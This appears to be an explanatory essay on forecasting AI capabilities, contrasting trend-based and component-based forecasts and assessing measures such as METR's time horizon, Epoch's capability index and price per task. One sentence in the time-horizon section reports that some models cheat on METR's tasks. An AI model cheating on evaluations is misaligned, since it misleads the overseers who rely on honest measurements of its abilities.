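# Forecasting AI capabilities from overall performance trends rather than from components

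## Two ways to forecast a technology

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, and by when, on grounds that other people can check. Governments use it to plan research and weapons, and firms use it to decide where to invest. A forecaster can treat the technology as a whole and extend the trend in what it does for its users, or judge each technique, input and missing piece separately and combine those judgements into a forecast. The two methods often give different dates for the same event.

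Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when an AI system will be able to complete, on half of its attempts, a software job that takes a skilled programmer a month, or roughly 160 hours. To keep the arithmetic easy, we can use invented figures: the best system today manages five-hour jobs, and this record has doubled every six months for several years. Going from 5 hours to 160 is a factor of 32, or five doublings, so she extends the trend and predicts that it will take two and a half years, without specifying how the improvement will happen.

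Her colleague lists three problems that stand in the way. The system loses track of what it did days earlier. It often fails to notice that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it. Nobody has a good way to train a system on jobs so long that a single attempt takes weeks. He asks the people working on each problem how long they need, and they say two, three and six years. A month-long job requires solving all three, so he answers six years, or longer if his list has left something out.

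Both answers are reasonable, but either could be wrong. The trend forecaster would say two and a half years even if the methods behind the record were about to stop producing improvements. Her colleague's answer depends on his list being right and on nobody finding a way around an item on it. For instance, a system that keeps good written notes may not need a better memory.

She makes an aggregative forecast by extending the trend in the system's overall performance, without predicting which techniques will produce it. He makes a component-level, or disaggregative, forecast by combining separate judgements about techniques, inputs, missing abilities or necessary steps.

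An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a body of data or score well on practice tasks. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this procedure uses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

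Training compute is an input variable, which measures what goes into a system. The length of job that a model can finish is a functional variable, which measures what the system does for its users and would be defined the same way even if engineers replaced everything inside the program. An aggregative forecast needs a functional variable. A component-level forecast of the same quantity can also use input variables, because inputs are among the components.

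### Where the distinction comes from

This kind of forecasting developed around military planning. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) describes an early example, the 1945 report *Toward New Horizons*, which surveyed technology from the Second World War for the US Army Air Forces and suggested directions for further research. Interest in forecasting surged two decades later. In *Technological Forecasting*, Mansfield (1976) called the growth of attention over the preceding ten years "spectacular" and pointed to new journals and firms devoted solely to the subject.

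The boom brought attempts to classify the methods. In a 1967 survey for the OECD, Erich Jantsch divided forecasts into exploratory and normative. An exploratory forecaster starts from the present and works out where it leads, while a normative one starts from a goal and works back to what it requires. Both forecasts of the month-long software job are exploratory, so Jantsch's distinction does not separate them. In a 1971 report for the US Department of Defense, *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials*, the National Materials Advisory Board distinguished speculative methods, which rest on expert judgement, from extrapolative ones, which rest on data series. This is closer to the distinction between forecasting a whole technology and forecasting its parts, but it classifies forecasts by their evidence, and expert judgement and data series can each be used to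 forecast the whole or a part.

François Hetman gave a fuller inventory in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. He tabulated fourteen classifications from 1967 to 1975. None of them contains the words "aggregative" or "disaggregative".

Gonod (1990), a consultant to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, drew the closest match to this distinction in *Technological Forecasting*, under other names. In what he called ontological logic, the forecaster observes the technology as a whole and describes how it evolves, often without investigating causes. In teleological or causal logic, the forecaster considers the constituents and uses a model to explain how they move the whole. Gonod added that a synthesis of the two was still to come.

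Robert Ayres was the best-known advocate of the whole-system approach. He defended forecasting by envelope curves in a 1968 book chapter and then in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969), which Gonod names as the basic literature of the field. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) restated the idea behind that defence, writing that the economy has a lot of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them. By then, though, he had come to doubt that exponential growth would last through the century.

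The modest claim that trends have inertia gives forecasters a starting assumption when there is no particular news, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a break. It doesn't settle how long the inertia lasts, or whether it applies to the economy as a whole, the performance of aircraft, or the performance of one type of engine. Envelope curves were an answer to the question of which trend has inertia.

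### S-curves and envelope curves

A single technique usually improves along an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, while few people work on it and the basics still fail. It speeds up once the technique works well enough to attract money and effort, then slows again as performance nears a ceiling. This ceiling is often physical. One of Gonod's examples is the propeller, whose efficiency has a theoretical limit.

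When the function matters enough, people look for another technique with a higher limit. According to Gonod, for example, the electron microscope improved on the resolving power of the optical microscope by a factor of a thousand or even ten thousand. By 1990 the electron microscope was approaching saturation too, and he expected further progress to come from instruments based on a different principle, the tunnel effect.

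To draw an envelope curve, a forecaster plots the S-curves of successive techniques that serve the same function, then draws a line touching the top of each. Hetman says the method assumes Ayres's inertia and continuous substitution, in which the newest system takes over before the old one has used up all its possibilities. In Hetman's account, the method's main advantage is that it avoids the saturation effect. Anyone who extends the curve of a single technique will eventually forecast a standstill, because every technique reaches one.

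Hetman also describes a special case, the functional capability curve, which shows the greatest capability that any system reaches in performing a function, whatever technique it uses. The direct equivalent for AI is the capability envelope, the best performance that any AI system reaches on a functional variable at each date. A forecaster plots it the same way whether a record came from a larger training run, a new training method or a model that works longer on each answer.

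But the kind of event being forecast matters. Hetman reproduces a list of seven levels that a forecast may address, among them new scientific understanding, demonstration in a laboratory, a full-scale prototype, first operational use, wide adoption and social consequences. He blames much of the confusion in the field on people who mix these levels. The question about the month-long software job concerns demonstration, so a correct answer would not settle when companies will hand such jobs to AI.

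Many published envelopes are straight lines on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, where equal steps mean equal multiplication, so they show exponential growth. Hetman expected them to bend in the long run into an S-curve of their own. One of his charts shows the top speed of vehicles from 1750 to 2000. The envelope runs over express trains, cars, piston-engined aircraft, jets and missiles to chemical rockets. Above these machines, which people had built, the chart adds a nuclear rocket and interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft, on the assumption that the sequence would continue. No nuclear rocket had flown by 2000.

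Hetman reports that most writers at the time thought envelope curves particularly suitable for technological forecasting, and some even hoped to discern breakthroughs with them. He was less enthusiastic, because the same examples had appeared in the literature for a decade. His complaint is fair, since a few curves chosen after the fact are little evidence of how often the envelope will hold for a forecaster who picks a function in advance. Research on the idea has continued beyond those first examples. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* brings together ten years of work at Oxford on statistical models of performance curves.

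### Why specialists may forecast too little

The case against component-level forecasts is that they leave out some future progress. Specialists know the existing techniques and their limits better than anyone, and when asked how good a technology will be in twenty years, they work out how far those techniques can go. But some of the improvement over that time will come from methods that do not exist yet or that currently perform badly. Careful specialists leave these out because they do not count on advances they cannot name.

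The record at any date is the highest performance achieved by any existing technique. If a forecaster correctly judges the techniques she considers but leaves others out, her forecast can match the record or fall below it, but can't exceed it. Her omissions don't cancel out, because each one can only lower her forecast or leave it unchanged.

The standard example comes from computing. Gonod recalls that governments and firms invested in large centralised data-processing systems, a rational choice at the time, before the microprocessor made those systems obsolete. He says nobody had envisaged the microprocessor, the transistor or the laser. More generally, he argues that some layers of a technology are easier to forecast than others. Nobody can forecast the discovery of a new scientific principle, but the gradual refinement of processes is less unpredictable. If he is right, forecasters who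 work from components do best on the parts that matter least over a long period.

Yet a discovery can be unpredictable without being improbable. In 1986 Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, discovered ceramics that become superconducting at higher temperatures than any material known before. Gonod judges that no one could have predicted the date, but that the discovery was not improbable, because the principle was known and research programmes were under way. An envelope forecaster takes roughly this view of every next technique, expecting one without knowing which or exactly when. Gonod also records that the discovery prompted a rush of hasty extrapolations about applications, which faded as physicists met theoretical obstacles. So specialists who have just seen a new technique can also overestimate what it will do.

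Asking more specialists does not obviously help. In the 1960s, the usual way to pool their views was Delphi, which Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation explained at a US Air Force symposium in October 1967 (Dalkey 1967, in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*). Each specialist answers a questionnaire in private, typically about when certain technologies will become possible or how well they will perform. The organisers send back a summary of all the answers. Specialists whose answers are far from the middle give their reasons, everyone revises, and after a few rounds the organisers take the median as the group's view.

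On questions with known answers, of the kind an almanac would settle, the median moved towards the truth more often than not. For forecasts with no answer to check against, Dalkey claimed only that opinions converge. Opinions also converged without feedback from the group. In one test, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the group's replies and answered again, while a control group of 11 reconsidered their answers without feedback. On all but two questions, the control group converged about as much as the others, and its answers were as accurate. Dalkey also noted that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. Taking the median smooths out individual quirks but does not correct a gap in knowledge that the whole panel shares.

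Wagenvoort (2026), an Oxford thesis on S-curves and the energy transition, reports that the standard way of fitting an S-curve to data puts the ceiling too low. The thesis studies how technologies spread through an economy, so the finding may not apply to how well they perform. Still, it suggests a second reason that forecasts can be too low, even when the forecaster is considering the right technique.

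The argument assumes that specialists judge the known techniques soundly, but engineers are notoriously optimistic about the cost and duration of projects they have already begun. It also assumes that new techniques will arrive within the forecast period. A component-level forecaster can respond by adding a numerical estimate for methods nobody has thought of yet. An aggregative forecast is also not always possible, because it needs reliable data over time, which the National Materials Advisory Board found were frequently missing even for stable and mature technologies.

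### An example with four techniques

A small calculation shows how large the difference between the two forecasts can be, and what it depends on. Suppose four techniques serve the same function, and each follows a logistic curve, the simplest formula for an S-curve:

performance at year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the year in which the technique reaches half its ceiling) and k is the steepness. The four techniques have ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with midpoints at years −5, 5, 15 and 25. Each has a steepness of 1 per year.

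| Year | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.07 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.93 | 0.67 | under 0.001 | 9.93 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 0.05 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 6.7 | 99.3 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |

The best value is about 1 at year 0, about 10 at year 10 and about 99 at year 20. It grows tenfold in ten years, which means that it doubles every three years. The path is bumpy, because the record rises steeply in the middle of each technique's life and then lies almost flat until the next one takes over, but it never strays by more than a factor of two from a straight line on a logarithmic chart. (An envelope in Hetman's strict sense, touching the tops of the curves, runs parallel to this line and about 1.8 times higher.)

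Two forecasters in year 10 are predicting the record in year 20. One knows technique 2 thoroughly and predicts 10, because the technique has reached 9.93 and its ceiling is 10. She is right about that technique, but her forecast is too low by a factor of ten. The other ignores the techniques, extends the line through the records of year 0 and year 10, and predicts about 100.

Technique 3 already exists at year 10, but the specialist has reasonable grounds for dismissing it. It scores 0.67, which is about a fifteenth of what the technique in use scores and less than even the obsolete technique that technique 2 replaced. If she goes to the other extreme and extends its current growth of about 2.7-fold a year, she forecasts roughly 14,000 for year 20. To get the right answer from the components, she needs to know technique 3's ceiling when the technique has reached less than one per cent of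 it.

The envelope forecaster can also go wrong, by looking at too short a record. The best value rises by only about one per cent in the year before year 10, so a short series ending then looks like the end of progress. In the year before year 5 it rises by 86 per cent, and ten more years at that pace would take it to nearly 2,500, when the true figure for year 15 is 50. In both cases she would be extending part of one S-curve and mistaking it for the envelope. She needs a record that spans at least two techniques to learn anything about how one technique succeeds another.

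If technique 3 instead fails for a reason nobody could see at year 10, or nobody pays for its development, the best value at year 20 is still 10. The specialist is then exactly right, and the envelope forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten in the other direction. She could not have foreseen this from the data up to year 10, because they are the same whether or not technique 3 later succeeds.

What happens after year 20 depends on whether each technique can be developed without the earlier ones. If technique 4 doesn't depend on technique 3, it passes 10 a few months after year 20 and reaches 500 at year 25, the same value as if no technique were missing, so the envelope forecast for that year is still good. If technique 4 needed technique 3, the record stays at 10, and by year 30 the extended line is too high by a factor of a hundred.

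## Choosing a performance measure to project

A forecaster has to choose a measure of performance before extending a trend. AI performance has no agreed unit, so this choice is harder than it is for aircraft speed or the resolving power of a microscope, which have standard physical units. Published charts use test scores, task lengths, index points, dollars or amounts of computation, and a forecast in one of these may not translate into any of the others.

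### What a good measure needs

*A functional approach for studying technological progress*, by Koh and Magee, offers a useful model from outside AI. It defines a technology by the job it does, whatever device does it. Koh and Magee applied this approach to information technology in 2006 and to energy technology in 2008. For information technology, they chose separate measures for storing, moving and transforming information, all of which apply to any device. One storage measure is the amount of information that fits into a cubic centimetre, which they tracked from punched cards through magnetic tape to discs.

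The storage density series has most of what a forecaster needs. It tracks something users care about, because people want their records to take up little space. Its definition doesn't depend on holes, tape or lasers, so a new device can be added without changing it. Disc rotation speed wouldn't work in this way, since a punched card doesn't rotate. Storage density also had a lot of room to grow, and a doubling always means fitting the same records in half the space. Engineers can calculate it the same way for a card and a disc, so devices from different generations can be plotted on one curve.

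A good functional variable measures what users want, does not depend on a particular technique, is not close to a ceiling, has units that keep their meaning, and allows comparison across generations. Few measures meet all five criteria. Even storage density does not capture what the device costs or how long it takes to find a record.

For AI, the requirement about units is the hardest to meet. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure satisfies it. He wants an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. In his view, every available measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself, so a chart may badly distort the actual progress.

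Lewis's objection is a serious one to statements such as "the latest model was a bigger leap than the one before". It matters less for a forecast of when the record will reach a stated value on the same measure. That forecast requires the trend to stay regular and the stated value to describe something people care about. The objection becomes pressing again when the forecaster extends the line into a range where nobody has checked what a unit means.

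### Benchmark percentages and training compute

A model's percentage score on one benchmark is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor measure to project because it cannot exceed 100 and the same improvement adds fewer points near that ceiling. Suppose an improvement multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by 2.7. A score of 50 per cent would rise to 73, but a score of 95 would rise only to 98. A straight line through such scores eventually passes 100 per cent, which is impossible, and a curve that flattens near the top may reflect the scale rather than a slowdown in the technology.

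A single benchmark also rarely lasts long enough. The leading ones often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. A series that short may cover only one technique, which is not enough for an envelope. A benchmark percentage is the right variable only when the event being forecast is itself a score, such as the first result above 90 per cent on a named test. Even then, the forecaster should project the logarithm of the odds, which has no ceiling, and convert the result back to a percentage.

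Training compute has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It has a true zero, a physical unit and a long record, and it permits comparison between models many years apart. But users care about what a model can do, not how much computation went into training it. A developer can waste extra compute, or get a better model from the same amount by finding a better training method. Turning a forecast of compute into a forecast of performance therefore requires an estimate of how much performance a given amount of compute will produce, which is a judgement about components.

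### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure closest to Koh and Magee's approach. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rate each model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. Each of their 170 tasks took people between about one second and 30 hours. In one three-second task, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it makes a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

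The calculation starts with how long people take on each task. METR then runs each model on the task several times and marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half. The average slope on METR's original suite is roughly 0.6 when task length is counted in doublings, as it is here. At that slope, a model succeeds on about 65 per cent of attempts at tasks half as long as its horizon and about 35 per cent of attempts at tasks twice as long.

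The suite includes very short tasks, so one scale covers very different generations of models. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and 110 minutes for its 2025 model o3, two models that no single benchmark percentage could usefully compare.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. METR's idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

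The 50 per cent success rate used to define a time horizon is also an average over tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. So a user who retries a failed task will often fail again, and she cannot tell from a model's horizon which tasks those are.

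### Whose time counts

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow worker than the ordinary mean is. Where METR has no usable timings, it relies on an expert's estimate or on the time someone took while checking the task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the current suite.

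Some of these choices matter only a little. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that using the ordinary mean would raise average task times by about 25 per cent. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the averages, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would lengthen the estimates.

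Familiarity with the work matters much more. When METR timed people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer five hours, but someone who knows the project might finish them in 17 minutes to an hour.

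An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line, and so the forecast dates, without changing the doubling time. The earlier invented trend, which doubled every six months, reached a month-long job in two and a half years. If that job is a month's work for an experienced maintainer, it is 5 to 18 months' work for a newcomer. Using the newcomer's time adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or roughly 14 to 25 months, to the forecast.

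Timing people is also expensive, and each new benchmark needs its own human study before a forecaster can convert its results into time horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from the models' results instead. That would be much cheaper, but it requires a stable relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI.

### Half the time, or four times in five

Many users would not hand over a job that fails on every second attempt. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same fitted curve passes through 80 per cent. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives

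h₈₀ = h / 2^(1.386/β)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of the odds, 4 to 1. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The models in Kwa and colleagues' study had ratios between four and six. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent. If a model has a flatter curve, with a slope of 0.4, its 80% horizon is only an eleventh of the other.

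If both horizons grow at the same rate, as they did in the original data, requiring 80 per cent success only makes the forecast date later. The fivefold gap between the horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months in the invented example. Forecasters should settle on a success rate before they start, because it can change the date by more than many technical refinements.

A forecaster should not treat the 80% horizon as a second measurement, because METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers per model, h and β, and all the tasks together determine both. If a new model does better on very long tasks and no better on short ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything. METR says that a more flexible curve would be better but that the suite has too few tasks to support it. The suite also has too few tasks to measure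 horizons at very high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

### Does an hour keep its meaning?

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks of quite different lengths are about equally hard for AI. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted success on task families left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did,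 on all twelve scores they used.

This confirms part of Lewis's complaint, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's general ability, the result was almost identical to the horizons from the METR-style fit, even though they ignored human time. METR's chart may therefore record ability well, but with slightly wrong labels in the range of minutes.

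The labels matter for the month-long software job, which at 160 hours is more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or steeply among longer tasks, and no current data can settle whether it does. Where difficulty rises slowly, the horizon would increase rapidly with little real improvement, and where it rises steeply, the horizon would stall.

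Individual values are imprecise too. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limits are so high because these models solve much of METR's task suite. The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but the suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, and METR now calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Some models also cheat, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated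 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result can depend on how cheating is scored.

### Different work, different horizons

All these figures describe software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the formula to nine existing benchmarks to see how far the figures generalize. Where only an overall percentage was public, METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that percentage.

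The best models of early 2025 had similar time horizons, of 50 to 200 minutes, on software, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer through its screen. One likely cause is inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of such tasks, attributed 75 per cent of failures in one sample. Horizons for using a computer were growing about as fast as those for software, whereas Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

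The time-horizon measure does not work well in some domains. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A "1,000-minute horizon" would make little sense, because a longer video does not make the question about it proportionally harder. METR found a similar problem with freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

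The formula explains why a weak relation between task length and success produces extreme horizons. Suppose a better model adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success at every task length, which lifts a success rate of 50 per cent to about 65. Its horizon grows by a factor of 2^(0.6/β). With a slope of 0.6 the horizon doubles, but with a slope of 0.2 the same improvement makes it eight times as long. METR excluded a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25. Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers judge AI results on thousands of tasks from the labour market. They too found that success falls less steeply with duration than in METR's data, and they show how this turns small gains into very large increases in task length. Comparing a very long horizon for office work with one for software therefore requires knowing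 the slope.

A measure from a narrow domain can still be the right choice when the event being forecast falls within that domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. For a forecast about automated hacking, this series is more relevant than a time horizon for general software tasks. It needs the same checks on human times and slopes, and a forecaster cannot assume that models have the same time horizon in other kinds of work.

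### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. The method comes from item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

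score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method estimates all three sets of numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the published scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

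The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new one only on a hard benchmark, and a third on both. The third model's results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the other two models on the same scale. Epoch can therefore add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, without starting a new series.

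The formula leaves the size and starting point of the scale open, so Epoch fixes them by convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic studies test, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. On any one benchmark, each point multiplies the odds of success by a constant. If a 20-point rise takes models from 20 to 80 per cent on some benchmark, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.15, and the next 20 points raise the score to 98.5 per cent.

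The ECI scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130, and doubling a score has no meaning. A forecaster should extend the ECI as a straight line. A linear trend in the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because METR's formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. A steady number of ECI points a year would then correspond to a steady number of doublings of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found a linear increase over time, although their calculation of the scores uses neither dates nor compute.

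ECI scores have no meaning outside the index, so a forecast that the record will reach 180 does not show what such a model could do. Finding out requires looking at which benchmarks have difficulties around 180, and there may be none yet. The index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. The *Frontier Lag* audit lists five groups, covering coding, mathematics, agentic work (in which the model acts over many steps), general knowledge and writing. When the audit used a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, two of its main results kept their direction. This is mildly reassuring about the ranking of models, but does little to establish the size of the gaps between them.

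### Price at fixed performance

A forecaster can project the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance instead of the performance of the best system. Cost in dollars has a true zero, and users certainly care about it. But the two common ways of quoting the price can move in opposite directions.

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 2 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens because it reasons at length before it answers, so the task costs 4 cents. The price per token has fallen by four fifths while the price per task has doubled, and the two models could still have the same benchmark score.

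The price per task is a functional variable, unlike the price per token. A token is closer to an input, since the number needed for a task depends on how the model works. The price per task should also include failed attempts, because the user is paying for a successful result. If a model succeeds half the time and checking its work costs nothing, each success costs on average twice the price of an attempt.

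Deciding what "fixed performance" means is harder. To build a price index for AI services in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu estimates one capability number per model from all the available scores, much as the ECI does. Zhu rejects using any single benchmark because none covers all the models, many go out of use during the period, and each benchmark's flaws would affect the index. The capability units are arbitrary, but this doesn't matter here because they are used only to match models of similar quality, and the index itself measures prices. Errors in the capability estimates do affect the index, and they are larger for some models than for others.

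Price at fixed performance is useful for predicting when an existing ability will become cheap enough for wide use, but not when a new ability will arrive. For example, a month-long software job has no price trend to project until some system can do it.

METR has tried a measure that combines cost with performance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI achieves more improvement than human workers and above which it achieves less. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure has a meaningful unit and no obvious ceiling, and it does not reduce results to success or failure. But so far METR has applied it to only one project,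 using a very uncertain estimate of human costs, which is too little to establish a trend.

### One number for uneven abilities

All of these measures reduce many abilities to one number, even though AI abilities are uneven. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, praises the time horizon for putting very different tasks on a common scale. He also notes that AI still fails at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, yet quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. The time a task takes people therefore cannot account for all of the progress in AI.

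METR's newest results support this. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

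There is still a reasonable case for using one number. Models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them in Kwa and colleagues' data, so a shared scale of difficulty describes much of the pattern in their results. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. If that holds elsewhere, a single trend can give the right rate of improvement but the wrong level of performance for a particular kind of work.

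The risk of choosing the wrong measure is greatest when a job needs several abilities at once, because the weakest may determine when AI can do the job. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months involves other people. A programmer's month may include finding out what a client wants, using awkward software and settling a disagreement about the design. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI can do all of this should not use the software horizon without adjustment. She could define the event more narrowly, as completing a self-contained, checkable job of 160 hours, or find a data series for the ability most likely to lag.

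With the narrower definition, the 50% time horizon is the best available measure for the month-long job, because the target is a point on its scale. The ECI is a useful second measure because it draws on more benchmarks and doesn't depend on timing people. If one series turned sharply and the other didn't, that would be a reason to examine the measurements.

| Measure | Unit | Main weakness | Suitable for forecasting |
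|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one benchmark | Per cent of a fixed set of tasks | Ceiling at 100, often close | A stated score on that benchmark |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | An input, with no fixed link to performance | One component of a component-level forecast |
| 50% time horizon | Skilled-human working time | Few long tasks; human times depend on familiarity | The longest self-contained software job AI can do |
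| 80% time horizon | Skilled-human working time | Comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure | The same, where failure is costly |
| Cyber task length | Expert working time | Covers one domain | Automated hacking and related abilities |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points, with two models fixed at 130 and 150 | No meaning outside the benchmarks | The general pace of the frontier |
| Price per token | Dollars per million tokens | Ignores how many tokens a task needs | Developers' charges |
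| Price per task at fixed performance | Dollars per completed task | Needs a separate measure of performance | When an existing ability becomes cheap |
| Expenditure horizon | Dollars of budget | One project so far | Where AI research labour beats human labour on cost, once a series exists |

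## Building the series of best results

Published results for AI models come from many sources, with different dates, settings and test versions. Before extending a trend, a forecaster has to turn these results into a frontier series, a dated list of each new best result on her chosen measure. The procedure is simple, but careless choices can add or remove two years of apparent progress.

### From scattered results to records

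1. Fix the set of tasks, the version of the test and the scoring rule, including what happens when a model cheats.
2. Collect every model that someone has tested under those rules, and note the uncertainty of each result.
3. Date all models in the same way, usually by public release.
4. Sort them by date and keep a model only if it beats every earlier one.
5. Mark a result as a lower bound if the model has solved nearly everything in the test.
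6. When the test changes, start a new series with models that someone has run on the new version.

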